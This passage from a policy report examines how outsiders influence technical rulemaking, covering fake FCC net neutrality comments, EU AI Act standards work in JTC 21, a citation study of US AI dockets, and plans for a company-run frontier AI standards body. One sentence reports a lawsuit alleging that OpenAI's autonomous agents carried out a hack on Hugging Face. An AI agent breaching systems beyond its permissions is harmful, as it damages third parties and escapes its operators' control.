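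The extensions are still in the major browsers. In 2023, W3C transferred the power to decide formal objections from its director to a council mostly elected by its members. Such a council might be more sympathetic to EFF, though most of the voters electing it would be the same companies.

### Twenty-two million comments

Campaigners who can't win inside a committee can try to show that the public supports them. The largest attempt in telecoms concerned net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not block or slow websites or charge them for faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted strong rules in 2015 and in 2017 proposed repealing them.

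The FCC received more than 22 million comments on the repeal of net neutrality, and the New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021, Associated Press). A campaign funded by the broadband industry submitted about 8.5 million of the fakes, using real people's names without their consent (Law & Crime, *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*). Most of the other fakes supported net neutrality, including about 7.7 million that one college student in California submitted (The Daily Beast, *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*). Perhaps 4 million comments were genuine.

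The industry's campaign was meant to give the FCC "cover" for the repeal, according to an internal planning document quoted in Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. The Attorney General found that the broadband companies had broken no laws, and imposed penalties totalling $4.4 million on three firms that had collected the comments. The spending was odd, because notice and comment isn't a vote, and an agency can ignore a million letters that make no new point.

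Technical filings didn't stop the FCC from repealing net neutrality rules in December 2017 either. Almost 200 internet engineers and computer scientists had told the agency that its proposal misdescribed how the internet works. Specific comments had more effect in court. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld most of the repeal but sent three issues back to the agency. One was public safety, which Santa Clara County in California and others had raised in their comments. The county runs emergency services, so it could explain how a slow connection would affect them. The FCC considered the three issues in 2020 and kept the repeal, which resembles what Wagner found at EPA after public-interest groups won in court.

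Mass comments may still have a political effect. In 2014 the FCC proposed fairly weak net neutrality rules, received close to 4 million comments and adopted much stronger rules the following year. President Obama had publicly called for strong rules in the meantime, so it is difficult to say how much the comments contributed, though they probably made his intervention easier. Such a campaign needs far less technical capacity than taking part in 3GPP, but it depends on an issue that millions of people can understand, which rules out most clauses in a safety standard. Some other telecoms regulators pay consumer groups to prepare detailed evidence, but the FCC does not.

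The net neutrality rules have since changed with new administrations and court rulings. The FCC restored them in April 2024, but another appeals court struck them down in January 2025, ruling that Congress had never given the agency the power to make them. That August, the advocacy groups defending the rules decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court.

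## AI standards and codes in the European Union

Engineers can ignore the IETF's human rights guidelines without legal consequence. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, has more power because its standards carry a presumption of conformity with the AI Act once the European Commission cites them.

The committee has a lot to decide because the Act is vague about how safe a system must be. Article 9 requires the maker of a high-risk system to reduce its risks until those that remain are "acceptable", but the Act does not set an acceptable level. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, cites the academics Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, who observed that this is the first time companies will use harmonised standards to show that they respect fundamental rights. Earlier standards covered matters such as the flammability of toys.

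Standards committees tend to prescribe steps for a company to take rather than results it must achieve. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time, said this makes outcomes harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in AI standard-setting, gave the example of biased data. A company could take every required step to find and reduce the bias, comply with the law, and still sell a system that discriminates.

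### One requirement, from the Act to a published standard

Article 17 of the Act requires makers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for design, testing, data handling, risk management and incident reporting. EN 18286 is the standard that supports Article 17.

The Commission requested AI standards in May 2023 and revised its request in 2025. Before sending such a request, it consults four bodies recognised in EU law that represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers. Outsiders can influence the scope of the work at this stage. The request obliged CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they had helped these groups take part.

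The hardest argument was about which text to start from. ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, already had a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, which a Microsoft employee had edited. An expert who sat on both the international committee and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use it. But ISO/IEC 42001 focuses on risk to the organisation, whereas the Act covers risk to people's health, safety and rights.

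Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects 500 disabled applicants a year. The company expects to pay €50,000 a year in compensation, and fixing the tool would cost €200,000 a year (these figures are invented). If risk means risk to the company, it can reasonably leave the tool as it is. If risk means harm to the applicants, the €50,000 is irrelevant, and the company has to explain why 500 wrongful rejections are acceptable.

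The Commission ruled that the international standard was unsuitable for Article 17. The JTC 21 experts agreed to go through the subject line by line, following the international text only where it fitted. The dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year. According to one expert, nobody on the international committee had challenged its definition of risk until the issue came up in JTC 21. Spotting the problem required knowing the Act and reading the definitions, but not computing power or access to models.

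The working group agreed on its draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter Edition 11* (2025). (ETUC is the European Trade Union Confederation.) The rest went fairly quickly:

| Stage | Date for EN 18286 | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's request | May 2023, revised 2025 | Lobby the Commission or one of the four recognised bodies |
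| Choice of starting text | More than a year of argument | Very little without a place on JTC 21 or the ISO committee |
| Working-group draft | Agreed October 2025 | Join through a national standards body or a recognised organisation |
| Public enquiry | Closed 22 January 2026 | Send comments through a national standards body |
| Vote and publication | Announced July 2026 | Lobby a national standards body |
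| Commission's assessment | Citation published October 2026 | Write to the Commission |
| After citation | Any time | Persuade a government or the European Parliament to object |

The public enquiry took up at most 100 days of the almost three and a half years between the first request and the citation. The Parliament can formally object only after the citation, when companies may already have organised their work around the standard. If the Parliament objects, the Commission may keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

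The Commission's assessment gives NGOs a better opportunity to influence standards than it appears to. Its officials use a published checklist, which requires, among other things, that a standard leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests be reproducible. The invented 100-prompt test would have difficulty meeting these requirements, because two honest testers could easily get opposite results for the same chatbot. An NGO could point this out to the Commission without a seat on the committee. When a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of detail, the scope of the standards and the way they fitted together.

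### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the committee's participants, so Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other public sources for people who were described as involved, by themselves or by others. It found 143, of whom 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13, or 9 per cent, came from civil society. The group could not confirm every membership, and some members don't mention the committee online. It thinks its sample is unbiased, but consultants have more reason than most to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn.

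The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200. It acknowledged that industry was still the majority but called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards, and noted that many more experts in law and fundamental rights were taking part than in other safety standards. The committee has since grown to over 300 experts from more than 20 countries, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

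In March 2025, however, a group within JTC 21 surveyed its members, and the European Commission told the European Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The Commission gave no response rate and no separate figure for civil society. The full results are on a platform that requires a login.

The two counts may be closer than they seem. By Corporate Europe Observatory's figures, 65 of the 143 people, or 45 per cent, worked for neither corporations nor consultancies. If the survey let the 24 consultants describe themselves as independent, the share would rise to 62 per cent. Whether a consultant is independent depends on who pays them, and consultants don't have to declare their clients publicly.

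Headcounts are also a poor measure of who does the drafting. An officer active in one national AI committee told the investigators that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. A few well-prepared civil society experts could therefore have a disproportionate effect, but so could a company that pays several people to work almost entirely on standards.

A large company with offices across Europe can also join each country's standards body. Delegations from those bodies cast the votes, and Microsoft employees regularly head at least three of them. One expert recalled seven people from different countries voicing similar opinions in a meeting, before realising that "they all have the same line manager". Delegation heads must present the position their national committee has agreed, so they can't simply vote as their employer wants. But the national committees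 had few members from civil society, who made up two of the 89 on the British committee and 4 per cent of the French one.

Companies also disagree with one another. More than half of the corporate members in the count worked for European firms, most of which seemed to have a single representative. A small medical-device maker may have as much trouble as an NGO keeping up with Microsoft, and may want clear, testable requirements that the larger company would prefer to avoid.

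### What taking part costs civil society

Later accounts confirm the barriers that experts described to the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2023. One expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the documents. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC called collecting feedback while attending meetings "a full-time job". Experts typically pay their own travel and hotel costs.

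The EU funds part of civil society's work on standards. According to the European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, the consumer body ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year, the environmental coalition ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000. These grants cover all their work on standards, not just AI. If a specialist costs €90,000 a year, ETUC's grant would pay for four people, who would also have to work on standards for every other product that affects workers.

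ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups and has set up a task force to bring in more. ECOS mostly monitors the work. The fourth recognised body, Small Business Standards, holds a valuable position as leader of the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management, but it represents small companies, some of which sell AI.

Funding does not give the recognised bodies a vote. In slides from a January 2026 event, published by CEN-CENELEC (2026), ETUC noted that it would have to persuade the national standards bodies but doesn't have an expert for each of the 34 members. It rarely uses its right to file a formal opinion, which it described as "nice to have", with "limited teeth".

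JTC 21 has tried to make participation easier. In January 2023, at the suggestion of ETUC and Small Business Standards, it created an inclusiveness task group, which meets monthly. An ETUC representative has always chaired the group, and ANEC recently supplied a co-chair. The group ran the membership survey and proposed improvements based on the results. It also helps produce a free newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

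The newsletter helps readers follow dates and learn which drafts are coming. Confidentiality rules prevent it from describing disputed clauses, so readers who want details have to ask their national standards body. The editors also have limited resources. None of the contributors to the November 2025 issue could attend that autumn's meeting of the ISO/IEC committee on AI in Sydney, so they relied on its documents. Their absence matters because that committee writes many of the texts JTC 21 starts from. In late 2024, more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing were highly similar to international ones.

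### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. The group wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups: publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September.

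In its defence, the Commission said it didn't have the experts' affiliations to release, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each person. It accepted that, following a 2024 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, the public has a right to see finished harmonised standards, but argued that drafts and minutes are not yet law and that disclosing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also argued that applying its conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups to the committee would exclude AI companies and deprive the committee of their expertise.

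The last argument is a strong one against excluding companies, but it doesn't apply to disclosure, because CEN and CENELEC could let Microsoft's employees stay and still publish the name of their employer. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess its effect on the two bodies' business model.

In April 2026 Anjinho praised the Commission's cooperation but wrote that important transparency issues remained (the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). The court had not decided whether the public interest might also justify releasing agendas, minutes and lists of participants, and she wanted to know what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

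The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of their standards and was working to increase civil society's participation. She encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more transparent, and made several suggestions. These are not binding, so after 16 months the complainants still had no right to see who is on the committee.

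### Faster drafting and later duties

By autumn 2025 the standards were badly late. In October, CEN and CENELEC's technical board allowed some drafts to skip the formal vote and asked JTC 21 to set up small drafting groups to finish the six most delayed texts. Only experts who were already active could join, and the full working groups would then see the drafts for information and final comments. According to ETUC's newsletter, some working-group members objected, and the chair prepared a plan that took their concerns into account.

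Small groups probably do write faster, but civil society may have few or no people in them when the text is debated, and the wider group may see the text too late to reopen the debate. Newcomers had little chance of joining in time. Someone who applied in October 2025 and waited nine months for documents, as the non-profit expert did, would have received them in July 2026, when EN 18286 came out.

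The other standards were further behind. In November 2025 the working group on risk management was still settling disputes over its draft, and the groups on data quality and bias didn't expect working drafts until December. EN 18286 covers a company's procedures, and when the Commission cited it in October 2026, no cited standard yet covered the requirements for the AI systems themselves, including acceptable risk, accuracy and human oversight.

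Companies will need the standards later than planned because the 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for systems in areas such as hiring and education moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission justified the postponement partly by the lack of standards, so the slow work in JTC 21 helped companies get more time. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies had caused delays in the committee on purpose because they preferred international standards. The interviewees offered no proof, and writing the first standards to cover fundamental rights would have been slow anyway.

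The delay also gives civil society more time, which helps groups still looking for experts, but job applicants and benefit claimants have to wait longer for the Act's protections.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Their developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show compliance until standards exist. The Act lets the Commission's AI Office invite developers and national authorities to help draw up the code, while civil society, academics and other companies "may support the process". This wording gives NGOs a weaker role than developers from the start.

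The Commission appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the text, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. Nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest, and the Commission received 430 written submissions. Participants joined working groups and commented on each draft. Developers also had workshops with the chairs that other participants could not attend.

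The chairs kept control of the text and civil society could comment on the same drafts, so Corporate Europe Observatory overstated developers' role when it predicted after the first draft, in November 2024, that they would do most of the work. But the workshops let developers explain privately which commitments they considered unworkable. NGOs could not hear those explanations, so they could not challenge them. The arrangement resembles the EPA's contacts with industry before it published a proposal, except that the public knew about the workshops.

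The first draft of the code listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks, the severe risks that developers of the most capable models would have to assess. In the third draft, in March 2025, the chairs kept only four risks on the compulsory list: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They moved discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights to a list that developers could choose to consider. Civil society groups protested, as did several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act.

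The final code, published in July 2025, partly reversed civil society's earlier losses. The compulsory list still has four risks, but developers must also follow a process to identify others and consider risks to fundamental rights as they do so. They must therefore check for serious risks of discrimination, but they judge for themselves whether any exist. The civil society groups that wanted a compulsory assessment did not get one.

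Groups that wanted outside testing had more success. The final code requires independent external evaluators for the riskiest models, unless the developer can show that a model is similar to one already proven safe, or can't find a qualified evaluator after a genuine search. The second exception is a weakness because there are so few evaluators. Still, the requirement is a commitment that most developers had not made before.

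One possible explanation is technical capacity. Organisations that test models could propose specific wording about access and timing, but nobody had an agreed method for measuring how much discrimination a general-purpose model causes across a continent. Developers also had less reason to resist rules on weapons, because many already assessed that risk. The drafts can't show which explanation is right, and the chairs' own expertise may have mattered more than either.

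Most large developers signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show how it does so.

### Who the Commission consults now

The Act also created permanent bodies that advise the Commission and the AI Board, in which national governments are represented. One of them, the Advisory Forum, brings together companies, civil society and academics. At its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, it elected two co-chairs for two-year terms, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, represents non-commercial members, and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese AI company Starkdata represents commercial ones. The AI Office briefed members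 on enforcement and on recent AI incidents.

The Scientific Panel's independent experts advise on general-purpose models and can warn the AI Office about a model that may pose a systemic risk. They are not allowed to have ties to AI developers. The panel's chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, and its vice-chair is Nicolas Moës, who has led the AI policy NGO The Future Society.

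The Commission runs an expert body on AI under the kind of strict conflict-of-interest rules it considers unsuitable for JTC 21. However, the panel gives advice and doesn't have to write hundreds of detailed requirements that engineers can follow. Neither body makes decisions, but they give civil society early information, which NGOs outside JTC 21 mostly lack.

### Should the Commission write the rules itself?

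Yeung and Shaw argue for rules written by the Commission instead of a private committee. Article 41 of the Act already allows this in limited circumstances. The Commission may adopt "common specifications" if the standards bodies miss their deadline or if their standards don't sufficiently address fundamental rights. These specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard.

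This route has advantages for civil society. While drafting, the Commission must consult the Advisory Forum, which has NGO members and an NGO co-chair. EU law on access to documents covers the files the Commission holds, and governments vote on the result. Somebody would also be politically responsible for deciding what "acceptable" means. Giorgi accepts that standards are a reasonable place for technical details, but told Corporate Europe Observatory that lawmakers can't hand decisions about fundamental rights to private organisations.

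The main argument for having experts write the standards is that they have the necessary knowledge. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the work needs highly technical people with industry experience, and that companies will have to apply the result. A dozen officials managed to review the drafts, but writing them would take many more people, and the Commission has the same difficulty hiring them as METR does. It would probably have to ask the companies for help. When EPA wrote its own rules on toxic air pollution, industry still had far more contact with it before each proposal than public-interest groups did. If the Commission drafted the standards itself, companies could shift their lobbying to Brussels.

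A committee of rivals is also somewhat protected from a single company's bad idea. In the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, experts inside JTC 21 and officials outside it both objected to the definition of risk. Officials working alone with industry advisers might not have noticed the problem as early.

A mixed arrangement might keep most of the benefits. The Commission would set the limits that involve a political choice, such as how many wrongful rejections a recruitment tool may produce, and the committee would specify how to measure them. The Commission would need one or two specialists for each limit instead of a drafting department, and NGOs could argue about those limits in public.

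In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to adopt common specifications under Article 41 of the AI Act. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps left by late standards, and said it would reconsider specifications if a finished standard proved unsatisfactory. EN 18286 passed its assessment. The standard on risk management will be a harder case because it has to include a way for companies to decide which risks are acceptable. An NGO that can show that this method would let a discriminatory system through would have grounds to ask the Commission to adopt common specifications.

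## AI rulemaking and company-run standards in the United States

An NGO that objects to a European AI standard can at least write to the Commission, which has to assess the standard before citing it. The United States has no general AI law, so it has no equivalent step. Outsiders mainly take part through agency dockets, the public files where an agency collects comments on a proposed rule or a request for information. In November 2026, Tran and colleagues published a study of who supplies the evidence in those files.

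### Counting citations in 2,664 comments

The researchers searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, for terms such as "large language model". They kept 40 dockets, from ten agencies, that dealt closely with AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. These dockets drew 13,698 comments. The researchers removed near-copies from mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals. This left 2,664 comments.

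Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then extracted the citations. In a check against comments the researchers had marked up by hand, it found about 90 per cent of the sentences that cited a source, and about 82 per cent of the sentences it picked out were correct.

Longer comments have room for more citations, so the researchers used a statistical model that separates length from the type of commenter. Leaving aside differences between individual organisations and dockets, the model predicts

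$$\text{citations} = 4.01 \times r \times \left(\frac{L}{L_0}\right)^{1.261},$$

where $L$ is the number of words in the comment, $L_0$ is the length of a typical comment, and $r$ depends on who wrote it. For businesses $r$ is 1. It is 2.32 for civil society, 2.40 for universities, 1.67 for trade associations and coalitions, and 0.62 for individuals. A business comment of typical length therefore has about four citations, and a civil society comment of the same length has about nine. A company would have to write nearly twice as much to match it, since $1.95^{1.261} \approx 2.32$.

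Civil society comments cited about 3.4 times as many research articles as business comments and 2.2 times as many legal sources. Businesses cited mostly websites, with an estimated 17 research articles and six legal sources for every 100 websites.

Companies' comments are not the best documented, which is evidence against the view that civil society simply lacks expertise. They should be if companies steered AI policy by overwhelming agencies with technical material, as Wagner's theory of information capture suggests. Tran and colleagues conclude that information capture in AI probably does not happen through comments alone. They call civil society groups "honest brokers", a term for experts who widen the choices open to a decision-maker, because the groups draw on many kinds of sources. The data are not enough to support that label, because the study did not record what any comment recommended,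 and a group can cite 50 varied sources in support of one policy.

### What the count misses

Citations refer to published work, but the facts that companies have and NGOs lack are mostly unpublished. A company can report how often a model failed in internal tests, for example, without citing anything. The number of citations is therefore a fair measure of how well each side uses the public literature. Using that literature is the part of technical capacity that NGOs can acquire most easily, since an AI assistant can now find nine relevant papers in minutes.

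The comparison with businesses also somewhat overstates civil society's advantage in legal citations. Trade associations, which many of those businesses fund, cited 3.3 times as many legal sources as the businesses did. The researchers suspect that companies write short letters and leave the legal argument to their associations. Civil society cited only about 1.4 times as many legal sources as trade associations, a difference that could be due to chance.

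Some civil society groups also cite their own work heavily. In this part of the study, 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations, and 13 of the 38 were civil society organisations, more than from any other group. The many references an agency receives in such a comment may repeat one organisation's view.

The study can't show whether any of this evidence changed a decision, because many of the dockets have not led to a regulation. In finance, legal citations were associated with more shared wording in final rules, though that link was also uncertain. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that companies can also reach officials through lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress, among other ways.

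### Testing agreements and technical guidance

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the federal AI Safety Institute that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In 2025 the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Because the agreements are not rules, they have no comment period. CAISI has published some results, including a 2025 comparison of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models with American ones. NGOs can use these reports, but they have no right to ask for a particular test.

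The centre's independence from politics is also in doubt. Its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The article calls the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently its newer name. NGOs that trust federal testers more than company ones would have to consider who else sees the test results.

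NIST's guidance is easier for outsiders to influence. The agency took public comments on drafts of its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide it published in 2023. In 2025 it began a pilot called "zero drafts", in which anyone may send ideas, NIST staff write a preliminary text, and a private standards body then develops it. This could be an inexpensive way for an NGO to take part, because outsiders can comment on the starting text, which in JTC 21 only people who already had seats could do. But the NGO would have to stay involved after the private body took over the draft to protect any changes it had won.

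NIST's guidance is voluntary, but legislators can give it legal weight. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives a company a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI. Companies in Texas therefore have a reason to follow the guidance, much as companies in Europe have a reason to follow harmonised standards.

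### Executives and officials

In 2026 the White House dealt directly with the largest developers. In July it was negotiating voluntary standards for releasing advanced models, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). In August it invited AI companies to review its new safety framework (*White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework*, SiliconANGLE, 2026). Neither step required a public notice.

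Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that President Trump met the heads of the major companies on 29 September, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a document he published that day. The companies promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, independent audits, and an independent board-level committee to review reports on the controls. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce these commitments. Trump told reporters that the models were "very complex" and that it was hard for anyone to come in and examine them. In effect, he used the knowledge gap to justify letting the companies police themselves.

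*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reports that he had called for leaving AI "exactly where it is" a few days earlier. The accord may therefore have been the most anyone could get from this administration, and many NGOs have asked for an independent audit. But the procedure is a problem for them, because the accord went from private discussion to signature without a public comment stage. Industry also dominated EPA's early contacts on air-toxics rules, but EPA then had to publish a proposal and answer the public's comments.

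### A standards body run by the companies

The companies were also planning a more permanent system, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA is a private organisation, funded by its members, that writes rules for them, inspects them and punishes violations under the SEC's supervision. In April, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposed that the government regulate AI through a similar body under federal supervision. Google adopted the idea in June, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own version in July.

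Under Google's proposal, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Testing would be voluntary at first and later required for release in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The White House was reviewing a similar proposal that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop.

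The federal version then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed it, and the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further, according to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report by The Information. That report, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), said on 24 September that the three companies would go ahead with a standards body without government oversight. Their working name for it is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

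It would have four main tasks:

- supporting tests of models by third parties before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how companies should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors

The planners had not decided whether the body should also test models itself. Some thought CAISI lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to supplement its work, according to 李. They had not decided on membership either. The body would write the criteria for which models need evaluation, and Meta and many developers of open-weight models would probably fall outside the first round.

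The companies hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They do not appear to have announced a launch by early December, and the September reports do not specify most of the design.

### Seats, votes and data

The companies modeled their plan on FINRA, but several features that let outsiders influence FINRA come from the law and the SEC, and the plan has no equivalent of either.

| Feature | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned in September 2026 |
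|---|---|---|
| Members | Nearly every firm that sells securities to the US public must join | Undecided |
| Supervisor | The SEC | None |
| Board | More public governors than industry ones | Undecided |
| Draft rules | The SEC publishes them for public comment | No procedure announced |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | None announced |
| Public data | Searchable records of brokers' misconduct | No commitment announced |

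李's summary mentions no seats or votes for civil society and no right for outsiders to see test results. The closest it comes to civil society representation is a list of possible leaders, some of whom had not yet been approached. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI, were candidates for scientific adviser. Barnes would bring more testing experience than almost any NGO could, but an adviser has no vote, and METR might itself need the body to certify it as an auditor. Her appointment would not directly benefit consumer groups or unions.

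An NGO that could ask for only one thing should probably ask for published results rather than a vote. Three companies could outvote one public member on everything, but any competent outsider could use published results to check whether a model had met the standard.

### The developers' case

Each company that delays a release for more testing loses time to rivals that don't. A common standard removes that penalty if enough companies follow it. An article in Lawfare calls this the collective action problem at the heart of AI risk, and argues that financial regulators have nearly a century of experience using supervised self-regulation to solve such problems. It also reports that 80 per cent of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows, which supports government supervision as much as self-regulation.

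Another argument for company-run standards is speed. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026) argues that frontier AI "moves on a different clock" from federal rulemaking. The slow pace of EPA and JTC 21 supports this, since developers now release new models every few months. A body run by three companies could agree on an incident-reporting form in weeks.

The companies also employ many of the people who know how to test these models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Hassabis wrote that funding would probably have to come mostly from industry to attract "world-class technical talent" and pay for large-scale testing. METR has had trouble hiring even at very high salaries, which suggests he is right about the cost.

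Supporters can add that the realistic alternative in late 2026 was no federal standard. That is a strong reason to have the body, but not a reason for it to keep its test results private or leave out public members.

### What finance suggests about self-regulation

Critics have drawn warnings from finance. One is Graham Steele, a former assistant secretary for financial institutions at the US Treasury who now researches financial regulation, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Graham Steele* page. He wrote about the lessons of financial self-regulation for AI in September 2026.

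A case from the 1990s shows both the weakness of self-regulation and how outsiders can expose it. Nasdaq dealers then quoted stock prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, examined 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks and found that for 70 of them dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as $10⅛ or $10⅜. This kept the gap between the buying and selling price at 25 cents or more, so a customer who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged prices lost at least $250. With a gap of one eighth, the loss would have been $125. The dealers regulated themselves through the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor. In 1996 the SEC found that the association had failed to police them properly, and the association agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years.

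The professors had no seat at the association, but they didn't need one because researchers could get the price quotes. The government could then force a change. An AI standards body that kept its test results confidential and answered to no agency would lack both safeguards.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how the SEC gradually took over decisions that financial self-regulators used to make. It accepts that some of this was justified because such bodies can fine firms or shut them out of the market. A company-run AI body might also lose decisions to the government if it gained the power to impose real penalties. But federal supervision would not necessarily make it stricter while the president dismisses warnings about AI as "hoaxes". Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, wants independent standard-setting and auditing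 instead of a regulator that the White House controls.

Competitors and former regulators have also objected. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but a standard that only the richest companies can afford to meet would protect them. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission when it adopted strong net neutrality rules in 2015, argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that labs won't reliably decide in the public interest by themselves. Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, sees a wider shift toward providers setting the standards for judging their own systems.

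### Separating the money from the standard

The Council on Foreign Relations article, written while the federal version was still pending, gives the most specific design advice. One of its three authors, Elham Tabassi, was NIST's chief AI adviser. The article compares a body funded by AI companies with credit-rating agencies before 2008, which collected fees from the firms whose bonds they rated and gave high ratings to many bonds that later failed. FINRA's majority of public governors is meant to prevent such conflicts of interest, but the article warns that public members can develop them too.

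They propose splitting the work into three parts with separate structures and budgets: defining "safe" and "tested", building shared testing tools, and carrying out the evaluations. No AI company should fund the definitions. Companies would instead pay for the tools through an engineering group such as MLCommons, which already runs common benchmarks for the industry.

Hassabis's point about cost applies mostly to large-scale testing, which is expensive. Writing definitions mainly takes people, and a few foundations could fund a definitions body the size of METR. The foundations would have some influence over it, which is a problem, though a smaller one than having the regulated companies write the definitions. The writers would also need access to models to know whether their definitions made sense, and companies still control that access.

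The article also argues that the public won't trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. The EU code's drafters removed large-scale discrimination from the compulsory list of risks even though civil society could comment on every draft. The planned American body offers no comparable opportunity to object, so it might settle its list of risks before consumer groups and unions see it.

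### Using the promises that companies have made

Company commitments can still be useful to NGOs if a public authority is willing to enforce them. Illinois's audit law measures developers against their own safety promises, so a company that wrote the White House commitments into its published policy might have to show an auditor that it was keeping them. The Federal Trade Commission can also sue companies that deceive consumers, though Duball notes that Trump omitted it from his list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

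Some groups have gone to court rather than wait for a standard. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, working with the law firm Gerstein Harrow, filed a class action against OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face hack. According to Duball, the plaintiffs allege that the company broke the state's computer-fraud law and that the agents' autonomy is no defence. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, which they could not do by commenting in a federal docket, but they will need experts who can understand them.

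## Cognitive capture: how it works and how to detect it

The plaintiffs suing OpenAI will probably have to look for experts who trained at AI companies, so they too risk cognitive capture. The term became known through an argument about central banks.

### Buiter and the Federal Reserve

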